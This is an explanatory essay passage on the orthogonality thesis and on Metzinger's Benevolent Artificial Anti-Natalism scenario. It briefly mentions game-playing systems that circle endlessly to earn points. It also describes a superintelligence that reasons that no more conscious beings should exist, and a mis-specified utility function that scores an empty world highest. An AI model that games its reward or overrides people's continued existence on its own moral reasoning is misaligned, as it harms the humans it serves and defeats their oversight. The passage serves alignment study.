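Dung thinks current methods of building AI give some support to the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward function that its designers choose, and it can learn to do this well for many different functions. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points. He leaves open whether designers could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence with equally varied rewards. If only certain rewards worked, intelligence would constrain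 goals indirectly.

Even if any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, some combinations may be much more common than others. Suppose 95 of every 100 superintelligent systems turned out to be kind because their developers wanted this and found it easy to achieve. The orthogonality thesis would still be true, but learning that a system was superintelligent would be good evidence that it was kind. Critics complain that the word "orthogonal" suggests intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, which the arguments for the thesis don't show.

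*General purpose intelligence* argues against the view that all superintelligent systems would inevitably end up with the same few goals. Designers with other goals would have a strong reason to prevent this, and all of them would have to fail. A strong tendency toward the same goals is still possible, especially if most designers want similar things.

Tests of language models don't yet show a general tendency towards selflessness. But the results may reflect the models' training more than their intelligence.

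### Where goals and intelligence do interfere

The orthogonality thesis has exceptions, and Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the thesis that help to sort them. According to *weak orthogonality*, more or less any pairing of intelligence and final goal is compatible in at least one environment, while *strong orthogonality* extends this to every environment. The table shows whether each version holds for four agents.

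| Agent | What happens | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very simple program with a very complex goal | It can't store the goal | Fails | Fails |
| A genius who wants to be stupid | It makes itself stupid if it can | Holds if something can stop it | Fails |
| A brilliant program that wants to have no goals | It deletes its goal if it can | Holds if something can stop it | Fails |
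| A paperclip maximiser among powerful rivals | It adopts some of their values | Holds | Fails |

Miller and colleagues count the wish to be stupid as an exception to both versions. But in an environment where the agent can't alter itself, it would stay intelligent with its wish unfulfilled, so the weak version seems to hold. *General purpose intelligence* avoids the issue by excluding goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. It also remarks that an agent that wanted to be stupid would be unlikely to become intelligent.

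A bodhisattva's goal isn't one of these exceptions, because it is simple to state and greater intelligence would help her achieve it. The goal of having no goals is an exception, so one form of detachment is hard to combine with the power to rewrite oneself. This difficulty has nothing to do with selflessness, since a person could want to have no goals purely for his own peace of mind.

Pressure from others could make an egoist or a paperclip maximiser kinder. In a story by Miller and colleagues, machines from many civilisations adopt a little of each other's values to win each other's trust. In the end, nearly all of them care slightly about human welfare, which only one had cared about before. None of them has discovered that selfishness is a mistake. A machine that is far more powerful than everyone else also doesn't need their trust, so such pressure is weakest where people might most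 want it.

### A compassionate machine that would end humanity

Even if intelligence did lead to selflessness, people might not be safe. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that has no interests opposed to ours and fully respects the values we gave it. It finds that sentient creatures suffer far more than they realise, because evolution has biased them towards continuing to exist. It also finds that, by our own moral intuitions, relieving suffering is more urgent than adding happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best if no more conscious beings came into existence on Earth.

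This view is a form of anti-natalism, which assigns a negative value to being born. Anti-natalists generally object to having children and don't call for killing anyone. Metzinger presents the scenario as a tool for thinking and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He also doesn't assume objective moral facts, because the machine only tries to make our own values consistent.

The weight the machine gives to suffering makes a large difference. Suppose it compares three worlds and can measure their happiness and suffering on one scale.

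| World | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering | Minus suffering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 70 | 40 | 30 | −40 |
| Greatly improved | 95 | 5 | 90 | −5 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A machine that subtracts suffering from happiness will try to improve the world. If it counts only suffering, it will prefer the empty world even to the greatly improved one. On an intermediate view that counts suffering three times as much as happiness, the current world scores −50, below the empty world, but the improved world scores 80, so the machine should improve our lives and not end them. Metzinger leaves open whether his machine would give absolute priority to avoiding suffering.

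He also admits that the premise about how much creatures suffer might be false, or that people could make it false. Meditation, drugs or changes to the brain might give us lives that are clearly worth living, and the machine might help. But he doubts this would be enough, because wild animals would still suffer even if every human became a "vegan Buddha".

Metzinger's machine is detached as well as compassionate. It has no bias towards existence, so it would end itself without hesitation if it saw good reason to. Metzinger connects this bias in humans with the craving for existence that the Buddha described, and he predicts that people would go to war with the machine no matter how good its arguments were.

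A careless statement of the bodhisattva's goal could create the same danger. Suppose a programmer gives utility 1 to every future in which no being remains unawakened, and 0 to every other future. An empty world contains no unawakened beings, so it scores 1. To rule this out, the programmer would have to specify that the beings must be alive to awaken.
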